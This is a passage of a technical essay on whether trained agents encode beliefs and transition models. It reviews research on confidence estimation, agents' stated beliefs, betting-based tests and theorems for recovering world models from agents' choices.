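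Reinforcement learning can also make tools for estimating a model's confidence less reliable. In *Test-Time Confidence Adaptation Under RL-Induced Trajectory Shift*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied estimators fitted to a language model's reasoning to the same model after reinforcement learning. The AUROC of one estimator fell from 0.745 to 0.491, which is no better than chance, but estimators that relied less on the details of the reasoning still worked. The consistency of the model's answers across repeated samples remained useful for predicting whether an answer was right. A model's output probabilities may therefore still rank its answers by reliability after training has changed those probabilities.

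### Agents that write down their beliefs

A more direct approach is to have the agent state what it believes before it acts. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* tests this with three vision-language models that search for a hidden answer, such as which cup covers a red cylinder. On every turn, the agent writes down the answers it still considers possible, then either gathers more evidence or commits to an answer, which ends the episode. For most of the tasks, the simulator can calculate which answers the evidence still allows, so the researchers can compare the action, the stated belief and the evidence.

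The three often disagreed. The table shows the range across models before and after a new kind of training. Evidence counts as sufficient when the most likely answer has a probability of at least 0.95.

| Measure | Puzzles of the kinds used in training: before | After | Unfamiliar picture puzzles: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief line named exactly the answers still possible | 47–48% of turns | 41–60% | 76–82% | 69–75% |
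| Answers that came before the evidence was sufficient | 64–95% of answers | 35–43% | 96–100% | 84–90% |
| Agent committed although the evidence was insufficient and its own line named several answers | 8–68% of such turns | 0.1–1.3% | 3–9% | 0.9–2.2% |

The new training scored each action against the action of a teacher that knew the exact probabilities, but it never scored the belief line. Even so, the agents almost stopped committing to an answer while their belief lines left several open. The lines didn't become consistently more accurate.

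Rewarding accurate beliefs can make an agent's stated beliefs more accurate without improving its decisions. One model rewarded only for its belief line solved 24.6% of the familiar puzzles, compared with 24.5% without training, and did worse on the other tasks. When the researchers rewarded both the line and the action, the line was exact on 57% of turns, compared with 39% when they rewarded the same model for actions alone, but its accuracy on the tasks was about the same. The model also committed to an answer on 95% of turns where it stated one answer in its belief line but the evidence allowed several, compared with 44% without the reward for beliefs.

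The researchers conclude that the trained agents act on their stated beliefs, and one result strongly supports this. In the tabletop games, once the line named a single answer, the trained agents committed on about 79% of turns, whether or not the evidence was sufficient. Their decision to commit depended on the line, or whatever produced it, rather than on the evidence. When they committed after such a line, they nearly always gave the answer it named.

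But the training also made the agents generally reluctant to answer. It penalised an early answer heavily and an unnecessary extra step only slightly. In the unfamiliar puzzles, when the line named one answer too early, the trained agents committed to an answer on 20–56% of turns, compared with 61–74% before training. They followed a line that implied "keep looking" much more reliably than one that implied "answer now". The researchers estimate that 53–83% of the drop in early answers in the tabletop games came from agents acting on the line, and the rest from fewer lines that named one answer too early. A stronger test would be to edit the line and see whether the action changes with it.

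An agent's belief and action can also agree when both are wrong. In one game, a trained agent lifted four cups and updated its belief line correctly after each of the first three. The orange cylinder it was looking for was under the fourth, but the agent mistook it for a yellow one. It wrote that only cup 5 was possible and answered "cup 5". Most of the wrong answers that the trained agents gave in the tabletop games despite having enough evidence came with a belief line that ruled out the true answer.

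The lines are also limited as confidence reports because they list possibilities without their probabilities. An agent that thinks cup 2 is nine times as likely as cup 4 would write the same line as one that thinks they are equally likely.

### Stated confidence in long tasks

A numerical report can express such differences, but in a long task it may be unclear what the number refers to. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five large language models to state their confidence from 0 to 100 at every step of a web search for answers to difficult questions. At the last step, stated confidence separated successful attempts from failures well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on the models' output probabilities averaged above 0.60.

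Reported confidence was also much too high. Halfway through, it averaged 77%, but only 31% of the attempts eventually succeeded. At the end, it averaged 65%.

Li and colleagues attribute the weakness of early reports mainly to changes of direction. On one set of questions, the agent explicitly abandoned its line of search at least once in 87% of attempts. Confidence stated before the last such change was almost unrelated to success, but the relationship grew stronger over the next few steps. This fits the idea that early confidence is about the current search and not the whole task. However, steps after the last change are also closer to the end, when the agent has seen more evidence, so the timing alone can't show whether the change of direction or the extra evidence explains the stronger relationship.

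Coding tasks gave some further support. On these tasks, three of the models changed direction less often and their confidence halfway through was more informative, with AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change files, which constrains what the agent can do next, whereas a web search leaves the environment unchanged.

To predict success halfway through a task, an agent has to forecast what it will do next and what it will find. The early reports contained little of this information, even though the models judged finished answers well in their final reports. The models may still have had useful expectations about their next steps, but nobody asked them to predict a particular result. Perhaps even an ideal forecaster couldn't have predicted the outcome of these searches much earlier.

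### What the two kinds of number can show

Action probabilities show which action an agent prefers, but their size also depends on the scale of the rewards, the temperature and which actions succeeded during training. Before treating these probabilities as evidence of a belief, a researcher needs a reason to think that training made them match the belief, as imitation did in the chest game. Even then, the agent may have learned only how often to choose each action.

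A stated belief that changes with the evidence is a better guide to what an agent encodes, but the agent may not use that belief. For example, the untrained search agents wrote that several answers were possible and then picked one anyway.

Most of these beliefs were about hidden facts, such as where an object was. The chest game comes closest to testing a belief about transitions, because the agent has to work out what the key and the hammer will do. But a model could reproduce the scripted player's choices by learning how often the player switched tools after each number of failures, without estimating that the key works 80% of the time. The games' text also includes the result of each action, so a researcher could measure the model's forecast of an action's effect, rather than its choice of tool, by checking what probability it gives to "nothing" after it uses the key.

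## Whether calibrated bets on reward reveal a transition model

Training on reward can pull an agent's action probabilities away from its beliefs, but it pushes safe bets towards the truth. An agent in the example environment that has learned to bet well therefore has good information about its chance of a reward. Someone might argue that it must also know where its actions lead:

1. The agent's bets match its chance of a reward.
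2. Its chance of a reward depends on the transition probabilities.
3. An agent can't match a quantity without learning what that quantity depends on.
4. So the agent has learned the transition probabilities.

The third premise is easy to leave unstated, and it is the one that fails.

The first premise must require more than calibration, because an agent that follows the state-and-reward rule would be perfectly calibrated if it bet its average reward, about 0.64, on every trial. (To "bet 0.64" means to refuse safe payments below 0.64 of the prize and take larger ones.) To make the argument as strong as possible, suppose the agent's bets are right for both actions after every possible sequence of results.

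### Learning the chance of a reward directly

Let b be the agent's belief that S2 is the better state. Action a1 earns a reward with probability 0.70 if S2 is better and 0.30 if S3 is, and a2 does the reverse. The chance of a reward is therefore

after a1: 0.7b + 0.3(1 − b) = 0.3 + 0.4b

after a2: 0.3b + 0.7(1 − b) = 0.7 − 0.4b

The second premise is true because these numbers depend partly on the transition probabilities. If a1 led to S2 with probability 0.6 instead of 0.75, the chance of reward after a1 would be 0.42 + 0.16b. With b at 0.9, an ideal agent would bet about 0.56, compared with 0.66 in the example environment. Bets are more informative than choices about the transition probabilities, since the best choices are the same for every transition probability above 0.5.

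But an agent can learn 0.66 without learning 0.75. All it needs to remember is a running score. A reward in S2 or no reward in S3 adds one point, and the opposite results subtract one. The score fixes the ideal belief, and so the chance of a reward:

| Score | Belief that S2 is better | Chance of a reward after a1 | Chance of a reward after a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.012 | 0.305 | 0.695 |
| −1 | 0.100 | 0.340 | 0.660 |
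| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.660 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.695 | 0.305 |

Over many training episodes, an agent could fill in the last two columns by averaging the rewards it got after each action at each score. Three quarters of its a1 trials end in S2, so the average weights the outcomes correctly even if the agent never works out the transition probabilities.

Model-free learning generally estimates expected values by sampling in this way, as Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) explain in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A recurrent network could do this with its critic or with whatever output places its bets. It would have to keep track of the score, but the score is only a record of what happened in each state.

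An agent's bets on reward can match an ideal Bayesian's even if the agent has no transition model. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in a task where people try to find the more profitable of two options, the ideal Bayesian estimate can also come from a Rescorla-Wagner rule with a variable step size. This rule moves a stored estimate part of the way towards each new result. For example, if a single option's reward probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the ideal estimate starts at 1/2, then moves a third of the way towards the first result, a quarter of the way towards the second, and so on, without using any information about transitions.

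### Different transitions with the same bets

Knowing all the agent's bets on a1 and a2 late in an episode wouldn't be enough to work out the transition probabilities. Suppose the agent is sure that S2 is the better state. Its chance of a reward is then 0.70 after a1 and 0.30 after a2 in each of the environments below.

| Chance that a1 leads to S2 (and a2 to S3) | Chance of a reward in the better state | Chance of a reward in the other state |
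|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The second row is the example environment. In the last row, the actions always lead to the same states, and only the rewards are random. An agent that believed it was in that environment would be wrong about the transitions, but its bets on a1 and a2 would be perfect.

The bets don't match early in an episode, when the agent is still learning which state is better. A reward in S2 is weaker evidence in the last environment than in the example environment, and raises the belief from 0.5 to only 0.7. The agent would then bet 0.58 on a1, while an ideal agent in the example environment would bet 0.66. A researcher who watched the bets change over an episode could tell the two agents apart if both updated their beliefs correctly.

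Environments with a continuous range of states allow a more extreme mismatch. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a *deterministic* model, which predicts a single next state, can give exactly the right expected values in an environment where the next state is random. The proof requires a connected space of states, and transition probabilities and values that vary continuously. Under these conditions, if an action leads to either a state worth 0.9 or a state worth 0.1, some state must be worth exactly the expected value. A model that always predicts this state gets the value right, even if the action never leads there.

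Some successful agents plan with deterministic models that only need to predict quantities such as reward correctly. MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, learns its model by predicting rewards, values and its own policy, and is never trained to predict the next observation. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on three deterministic environments, including Breakout, and used each agent's model to predict the rewards that various policies would earn. The predictions were worse for policies that were less like the one that had collected the agent's data. Planning still helped the agents, partly because MuZero's search favours actions that its learned policy already rates highly, and the model is more accurate for those actions. Bets on such an agent's own decisions would therefore test its model where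 it is most reliable.

### The reply from bets at both steps

The best reply is that a researcher can also offer a bet after the transition, when the agent has seen which state it reached. In the example environment, an agent that is sure S2 is better should then bet 0.9 in S2 and 0.1 in S3. If p is the probability that a1 leads to S2, its earlier bet on a1 should satisfy

0.7 = 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p)

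p = (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75

The later bets rule out every other row of the table, since an agent that believed in certain transitions would bet 0.7 in S2 and 0.3 in S3. The method also works when the agent is unsure which state is better. If b is 0.9, the agent should bet 0.66 on a1, 0.82 in S2 and 0.18 in S3, and (0.66 − 0.18) / (0.82 − 0.18) is again 0.75. The method fails only when b is 0.5, because all three bets are then 0.5.

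Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, turn this calculation into a general method. They start with an agent's stored action values, its policy and the known rewards, and look for the transition probabilities that would make the values consistent. Each goal that the agent has learned to pursue supplies one linear equation for each action in each state. In the example environment, the two possible positions of the better state play the part of two goals. Writing x and y for the chances that a1 leads to S2 and S3, the equations are

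0.9x + 0.1y = 0.7 (when S2 is better)

0.1x + 0.9y = 0.3 (when S3 is better)

The only solution is x = 0.75 and y = 0.25. The researcher doesn't have to assume that the two probabilities add up to one.

An agent's values for a single goal often aren't enough to recover its transition model. In a maze where only the exit gives a reward, a square's value depends on its distance from the exit, so you can't tell from the values which of two equally distant squares an action leads to. For environments with finitely many states and random transitions, Letcher and colleagues prove that the values determine the transition probabilities if the goals are varied enough, which requires at least as many goals as states. With fewer goals, several models may fit the same values. Their extraction procedure, *P-learning*, then returns one that depends partly on its initial guess, so parts of that model may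 come from the researcher rather than the agent.

In practice, fewer goals than the theorem requires were often enough. In versions of a grid world called FourRooms, the transitions could be recovered almost perfectly with 1 goal when movement was predictable, 4 when there was wind and 20 when the agent could be teleported. Four goals, all about the arm's position, were also enough to extract a model from an agent that controlled a simulated arm. New policies trained entirely inside that model came close to the best possible performance on new goals about the arm's speed. The values evidently contained a good deal of information about how the arm moves.

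### Stored values can satisfy the same equation

The reply shows that an agent with accurate bets at both steps encodes the transition probability, but not that the agent uses it. An agent could pass the test with three stored numbers: 0.7 for a1, 0.9 for S2 and 0.1 for S3. Q-learning produces these values. Three quarters of its updates to the value of a1 move it towards 0.9 and one quarter move it towards 0.1, so it settles around 0.7. The researcher can calculate the transition probability as (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, but the agent never does this calculation or needs to. It picks a1 because 0.7 is larger than the 0.3 it has stored for a2.

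Any agent with accurate bets at both steps must pass. The true chances of a reward satisfy the equation, so bets that match them must give 0.75. This holds whether the agent plans or looks up numbers a programmer typed in. Once a researcher has established that the bets are accurate, recovering 0.75 gives no further evidence about how the agent produced them.

A researcher could learn more from inaccurate bets. Suppose an agent wrongly bets 0.8 in S2 and 0.2 in S3, although it is sure that S2 is better. If it calculates its bet on a1 from these values and a correct transition model, it will bet 0.65. If it learned the chance of a reward after a1 separately, by averaging rewards, it will still bet 0.70, and the researcher's division will give 0.83. So a bet of 0.65 would be evidence that the bet on a1 depends on the values of S2 and S3. But a Q-learning agent would also bet 0.65, because it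 learned the value of a1 from the mistaken values of S2 and S3. A researcher has to change something after training, such as the rewards, to distinguish a stored value from one the agent calculates when it bets.

The same limit applies to Letcher and colleagues' results. They write that P-learning can informally be seen as extracting the agent's "beliefs" about the world. With the simulated arm, however, the researchers, not the agent, extracted the model and trained new policies in it. The original agent might have been unable to use the same information to pursue a goal about speed. In their work on recovering models from policies, Richens and colleagues are careful to say that they aim to prove that an agent has learned how the environment really changes, not to recover the subjective model it uses to generate its actions.

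### Exact values with a wrong transition model

Reward bets also miss some errors in a transition model, no matter how many bets the agent makes, if the rewards stay the same. In *Dual-Frontier*, a paper under review about when agents should trust their world models, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that a model can be as wrong as possible about transitions and still give the exact value of every policy. They measure the error by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. It is 0 when the models agree completely and 1 when they never predict the same next state.

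The proof is a small example with two actions and two steps. The next state has two features, y and v, each 0 or 1. The agent gets a reward if y is 1, whatever v is.

- In both the real environment and the model, the first action makes y equal to 1 with probability 1/4, and the second does so with probability 3/4.
- In the real environment, v is always 0. In the model, it is always 1.

The model never predicts a state that can occur, so its total variation distance from the true distribution is 1. But a policy can affect the reward only through its first action, and the model gives the correct probability of reward for both actions. Every policy therefore has the same value in the model as in the real environment.

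In the example environment, this would be like adding a lamp that is always red to S2 and S3. An agent whose model always predicted a green lamp could still make perfect reward bets on either action. To catch the mistake, a researcher would have to make the lamp's colour affect the reward or ask the agent to bet on the colour.

The result is less damaging than it sounds. The rewards are known and identical in both worlds, and the model is wrong only about a feature that never affects them. It has the right probabilities for the feature that does. Total variation doesn't account for whether a feature affects reward, and it would also be 1 if the model got everything wrong. So the result doesn't suggest that an agent with perfect bets at both steps in the original example environment could be wrong about the 0.75 probability, because the state the agent reaches there affects reward and the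 bets determine the probability.

The blind spot is quite general, though. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) shows that if some feature of the state (perhaps the background of an image) makes no difference to the value of any policy, a model can give that feature arbitrary dynamics and still get all the values right. The paper also proves that any model with the right values for all policies is good enough for finding an optimal policy. An agent trained only on reward therefore loses nothing by ignoring such features, and its reward bets can't show whether it has learned how they change.

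The phrase "every policy" matters because it is much easier for a bad model to get the value of a single policy right. Zhu and colleagues give an example in which the model reverses the effects of two actions. An agent with that model that chose at random in the example environment would expect a reward half the time and get one half the time.

### What a bad bet shows

A bad bet doesn't prove that an agent lacks a transition model. An agent with a model can still bet badly if it is wrong about which state is better or about the reward probabilities, combines them incorrectly, or doesn't respond sensibly to the payments.

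Suppose S2 has been the better state for a whole episode, and an ideal agent would by now be almost sure of it. The agent should bet about 0.70 on a1, but it bets 0.60. The table gives four possible reasons and the bets the agent would make after the transition in each case. The last column applies the earlier formula to the three bets.

| What has gone wrong | Bet on a1 | Bet in S2 | Bet in S3 | Transition probability recovered |
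|---|---|---|---|---|
| It thinks a1 leads to S2 with probability 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.625 |
| It thinks the reward probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| It is only 75% sure that S2 is better | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Nothing, but it dislikes risk | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.04 | 0.68 |

Only the first agent has a mistaken transition model. The second and third have the right one, and their bets are identical even though they have made different mistakes. The fourth, which values a reward of x at x to the power of 0.7, has made no mistake, but a researcher who assumed it was risk-neutral would conclude that its model was slightly off. The bets in the first row could also come from an agent with no transition model, whose stored value for a1 is too low.

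Richens and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with inferring models from an agent's success at its goals. An agent could learn a world model and still perform badly because it plans badly. Their method isn't guaranteed to recover the model in that case, although a probe of the network's activity might find it.

Mistakes in choosing between bets are even weaker evidence when the options are close. In another of Zhu and colleagues' examples, one action succeeds half the time, and the model estimates this correctly. The other succeeds slightly less than half the time, but the model puts its chance slightly above half. If the second action's true chance is 0.49 and the model's estimate is 0.51, the agent will always choose the wrong action, even though its model is never off by more than 0.02.

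More data of the same kind may not reveal the cause. Zhu and colleagues prove this with an agent that plans using a separate world model and has three actions. The first never earns a reward, the second earns 1 with some probability k, and the third always earns 1. The agent's model wrongly predicts that none of them will earn anything. Its planner is also flawed, since it compares only the first two actions and picks the first when they are tied. The agent therefore always takes the first action and earns nothing.

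With a perfect model, the same planner would choose the second action and earn k on average. So the bad model accounts for k of the lost reward and the limited planner for the other 1 − k. But the agent never tries the second action, so its record is the same whatever k is. Even with unlimited data of this kind, an observer could do no better than to attribute half the loss to each, which may be wrong by as much as 0.5. The agent would also predict that its chance of a reward is zero and be right every time, so its bets would be perfectly calibrated despite its bad model and limited planner.

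Evidence about the action that the agent avoids can reveal the source of the agent's failure. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 400 pairs of small environments that matched in the agent's model and record but differed in the effect of one untried action. They identified the source of the failure 50.25% of the time from the record alone, which is about chance, and every time with evidence targeted at the untried action.

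A researcher can narrow down the causes of a bad bet in a similar way. If the agent bets well on simple gambles with the same payments, risk aversion is unlikely to be the cause. If it also bets correctly once it has reached S2 or S3, its belief and its reward probabilities are probably sound. An error that appears only in its bets on a1 and a2 would then suggest that its transition probabilities are wrong, though the agent might still encode the right ones somewhere in its network and fail to use them when it bets.

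## What bets on future states can prove

An agent can bet perfectly on rewards by averaging past rewards, without working out where its actions lead. The outcome of a transition bet depends on which state comes next, so tracking rewards isn't enough. But a single transition bet shows very little, because an agent that can bet for or against a1 leading to S2 should bet for it at any probability above 0.5. To recover the 0.75, a researcher needs a series of bets, each with a different probability at which the better side changes. Richens and colleagues construct these bets from goals.

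### Betting on a count

Their theorem is about agents that receive a goal and choose actions to achieve it. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the true state and doesn't choose at random. It must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to a certain length, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If the failure rate δ is 0.2, the agent must succeed at least 40% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent achieves 50% of the time.

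To find the probability that a1 leads from S1 to S2, the researcher gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways:

- start with a1, then take a1 in S1 another n times and reach S2 *at most* k times
- start with a2, then take a1 in S1 another n times and reach S2 *more than* k times

The opening action only commits the agent to one of these. From then on it has to keep taking a1 whenever it is in S1, and chance decides the count. The best it can do is commit to the likelier count, so its opening action is a bet. The researcher looks at this action for each k from 0 to n. With a true probability of 0.75 and n = 4, the bets are:

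| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.996 | More than k |
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.949 | More than k |
| 2 | 0.262 | 0.738 | More than k |
| 3 | 0.684 | 0.316 | At most k |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | At most k |

An optimal agent switches at k = 3, the median number of successes. The median is always within 1 of n times the true probability, so dividing it by n gives an estimate. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, describes the choices explicitly as bets and calculates

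estimate = (number of bets on "more than k" − 0.5) / n

which is (3 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.625 in this case. More attempts bring the estimate closer to 0.75. The last column below shows which other transition probabilities would lead an optimal agent to place exactly the same bets.

| Attempts (n) | Agent switches at | Estimate | Probabilities that give the same bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | k = 3 | 0.625 | 0.61 to 0.84 |
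| 20 | k = 15 | 0.725 | 0.72 to 0.77 |
| 100 | k = 75 | 0.745 | 0.744 to 0.754 |

The estimates are slightly low only because the formula subtracts a half. (Episodes in the example environment have ten trials, so the larger tests would need longer ones.)

### Mistakes, rare transitions and one-step goals

An agent that sometimes commits to the less likely count may switch at the wrong k. Richens and colleagues prove that with n attempts, the error in the recovered probability P is at most

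√(P(1 − P) / (n(1 − δ)))

This is the bound from the first section, with n now standing for the number of attempts instead of the number of sub-goals (n attempts make 2n + 1 sub-goals). For P = 0.75 and 100 attempts, the bound on the error is 0.043 if the agent is optimal, although the actual error in the table is only 0.005. If δ is 0.9, so that the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best agent, the bound is 0.14 at 100 attempts and 0.05 at 750. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs an accurate model to achieve very long goals, even if it usually fails at them.

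The bound allows much larger relative errors for rare transitions. If P is 0.01, an optimal agent tested with 100 attempts could be off by about 0.01, so it might treat the transition as impossible. Richens and colleagues accept this and say that agents with limited competence need only learn the more common transitions.

The bets show what the agent treats as likely, and a researcher can infer the true probabilities from them only by assuming that the agent is competent. An agent that wrongly believed the probability was 0.6 would switch at k = 60 when n is 100, and the researcher would recover 0.595. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers an agent's own model, accurate or not, if the agent acts nearly optimally by that model. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't be evidence that the agent has one.

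The method needs goals that last for several steps. If an agent with goals only about the next state picks a1 to reach S2, its choice shows that a1 leads there at least as often as a2 does. But both actions might lead there 1% of the time, or 99%. Richens and colleagues' proof for one-step goals uses the case where every action has the same transition probabilities. Any choice is then optimal for any one-step goal, so the agent's choices are compatible with every possible value of those probabilities. A longer goal helps because the agent has to weigh a transition against a count, which gives the researcher a scale. Nayebi's later results show that a one-step bet can also work if the researcher supplies a scale another way.

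### Recovering a known model

Richens and colleagues tried a simpler version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most 5 possible results. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour.

The simpler bets compare a run of successes with a run of failures. In the example environment, a1 leads to S2 four times in a row with probability 0.316 and to S3 on a single attempt with probability 0.25, so an optimal agent bets on the four successes. Five successes in a row have probability 0.237, so the agent bets on one failure instead. These two choices alone show that the probability of a1 leading to S2 is between 0.72 and 0.76.

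The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Maximum length of goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every group of agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. The recovered models were still fairly accurate because the agents did well on average, which suggests the method may be useful for imperfect agents.

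However, these agents were model-based by design. They estimated the transition probabilities from experience and used those estimates to work out the best response to each goal. The recovery method used only their choices, but the researchers knew there was a model to find. So the experiment tests the recovery method, but not whether model-free training would have produced a model.

The limit of 0.031 probably comes from errors in the agents' own estimates. After 10,000 steps, an agent has seen each combination of state and action about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 by counting outcomes in 100 trials typically gives an error of about 0.03. Longer goals can't reduce this error, because they can only reveal the agent's estimate more exactly.

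### Agents that bet at random

Many trained agents sample their actions from a learned distribution, and few are competent at every goal in a large family. Nayebi therefore drops the assumptions that the agent is deterministic and that it is competent at every goal. The agent may bet on each side with some probability, and only its average loss over the diagnostic bets has to be small.

The proof starts with a single bet. Suppose the better side wins with probability 0.5 + m, and the agent picks the worse side with probability w. It then loses a fraction

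w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

of the success it could have had. At k = 2 in the first table, m is 0.238, so an agent that picks the worse side one time in ten loses 6.5%. When m is close to zero, picking the worse side costs almost nothing. A low average loss therefore means that the agent rarely bets wrongly except where the two sides are nearly even, and that happens only when k is near the median. The researcher can thus find the median approximately.

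The resulting guarantee is weak for moderate n. One version bounds the average error by about 1.73/√n plus 1.5 times the average loss, plus a term that shrinks like 1/n. With 100 attempts, the first term alone is 0.17. Nayebi notes that the proof uses a deliberately general inequality that can be loose when n is small. The guarantee also covers only the average over all transitions, so the estimate for any particular transition could be much worse.

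For an agent that bets at random, Nayebi's formula adds up the probabilities of betting on "more than k" instead of counting bets. The resulting estimate can be wrong if the agent makes mistakes at the same rate for every k. For example, an agent might know that the probability is 0.75 but place the better bet only 90% of the time. With 100 attempts, the sum is 75 × 0.9 + 26 × 0.1 = 70.1, and the estimate is 0.696. More attempts won't fix this, because the estimate approaches 0.70. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the agent's average loss is close to 10%, but a researcher relying on the estimate would wrongly conclude that the agent believes the probability is about 0.70.

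Cifuentes extends Richens and colleagues' theorem to random choices, using a different estimate that would suit this agent better. The estimate is based on the largest k at which the agent is at least as likely to bet on "more than k" as on "at most k". For the noisy agent, k is 74, so the estimate is 0.74. The noise doesn't affect the estimate as long as the agent is more likely to choose the better bet.

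Cifuentes has to assume a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a coin for every bet wins half the time, and even the best agent can win at most every time, so the coin-tosser's failure rate is never above 0.5, yet its bets reveal nothing. Below that limit, the guarantee is still weaker than for deterministic agents. With P at 0.75, δ at 0.2 and 100 attempts, the bound is 0.077, compared with 0.048 in the original theorem. Cifuentes compares this to randomised primality tests, which rely on less number theory than deterministic ones.

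Cifuentes also shows that an agent needn't be competent at such a wide range of goals. A count goal such as "at most k successes" covers a huge number of possible sequences, but goals that offer only two sequences, such as four successes in a row or one failure, are enough. With these, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound, and the number of goals in the proof grows only in proportion to n. Richens and colleagues had already used two-sequence goals in their experiment, but described the guarantee for them as weaker than the one for counts.

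### A report that doesn't affect the environment

In the count goals, the agent places its bet with an ordinary action. Nayebi separates the bet from the action by giving the agent a *report bit*, an extra two-valued output that doesn't affect the environment. The agent sets the bit, the environment then carries out a fixed sequence of actions, and the agent wins if the bit correctly indicates whether some event followed. Since the agent can't change the actions after betting, it can't make its bet come true.

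Nayebi uses the report bit for environments in which the agent sees only part of the state. In the example environment, the bet "take a1 and get a reward" has a 0.695 chance of winning after two rewards in S2 and a 0.305 chance after two rewards in S3. An agent whose memory was the same after both histories would have to bet the same way after both. It would win half the time on average instead of 69.5% of the time, a relative loss of 28%. Nayebi proves more generally that if an agent's average loss is low enough, its memory must differ between histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

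The theorem is good evidence for something like a belief state, but in this example it provides little evidence about transitions. The chance that a1 leads to S2 is 0.75 after every history, so an agent can always place the better bet without remembering anything. To address this kind of problem, Nayebi requires the set of bets to include enough confident ones with each answer. Adding "take a2 and reach S2" would satisfy that requirement here, but an agent could still do perfectly by storing a yes for a1 and a no for a2.

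Nayebi proves that even-money bets can't identify the probabilities in general. In the proof, a hidden fact determines at the start whether the agent will see a long run of zeros or a long run of ones. The run is zeros with probability r, where r is above one half. The best bet is the same for every such r, so an optimal agent's answers don't show whether r is 0.6 or 0.9. Counting can't help, because every later observation repeats the first. The count goals worked for a1 because each attempt was an independent draw.

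Nayebi supplies a scale by letting the agent choose between a bet on the event and a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that puts the chance of reaching S2 at 0.75 will prefer the bet to a lottery with a 0.70 chance, but will prefer a lottery with a 0.80 chance to the bet. The researcher can find where the agent switches by offering many lotteries, just as with safe payments of different sizes. Unlike a safe payment, the lottery offers the same prize as the bet, so the agent's dislike of risk doesn't move the switching point. A delay doesn't move it either if both options deliver the prize at the same time.

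An agent with small losses can still make large errors. Nayebi shows that with K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error is at most twice the average loss plus 1/(4K²). With 20 lotteries and an average loss of 1%, the agent's typical error could be as large as 0.14. An agent that switches at 0.61 instead of 0.75 chooses wrongly only for lotteries between those two values, where the options are almost equally good, so training on reward would do little to correct the error.

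Cifuentes handles partial observation differently, keeping the original goals and stating them in terms of the true states. The theorem then holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can act at random until it has taken a1 in S1 often enough, and only its first action depends on the transition probability. Cifuentes calls the result "somewhat counterintuitive" and points out that the agent could achieve a goal without knowing that it had done so. Acting at random is optimal here only because the goals have no time limit. If the goals were stated in terms of the agent's observations, an agent to which every state looked the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probabilities.

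Perfect bets on transitions would also leave unsettled some questions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose a1 and a2 each lead to S2 half the time. A hidden coin toss might determine the next state regardless of the action, or it might determine which of the two actions leads to S2. If a1 has just led to S2, a2 would have led there too in the first case but not in the second. The agent can take only one action at a time, so the same transition bets are correct in both cases. Nayebi proves that transition probabilities don't in general determine the answers to such questions.

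### Agents trained on a single reward

These theorems apply to agents that are already good at the diagnostic bets. Wang and colleagues' network can't make those bets, because it has no input for a goal and no output for a report. It is good at earning one kind of reward, which may require much less knowledge.

Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, find that learning an optimal policy for a single reward gives someone log₂ m bits of information about the environment for each state, where m is the number of actions. This holds for any reward that isn't the same everywhere, and for the usual ways of adding up rewards over time. A rule that picks one of m actions in each state can't carry more information than this, so an optimal policy is as informative as such a rule can be.

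An optimal policy for one reward carries very little information about an environment's transition probabilities. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the size that Richens and colleagues used, has 1,900 independent transition probabilities, and the policy carries about 46 bits about all of them together. In the example environment, once the agent knows that S2 is the better state, its choice in S1 provides one bit, which shows that a1 is better than a2. Specifying a probability to two decimal places would take 6 or 7 bits.

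Nayebi also holds that if an agent's goals never test some distinction, no theorem can show that the agent has to make it. Richens and colleagues make the bolder claim that there is no way to train an agent to generalise to long tasks without it learning a world model. That follows for agents that can achieve the count goals Richens and colleagues use, or other goals that reveal as much. But an agent could be versatile in most ordinary ways and still be bad at judging whether 100 attempts will bring more than 74 successes. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would also be sufficient, which is plausible, but they leave finding them to future work. The two-step task alone is not sufficient.

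### Training an agent to bet

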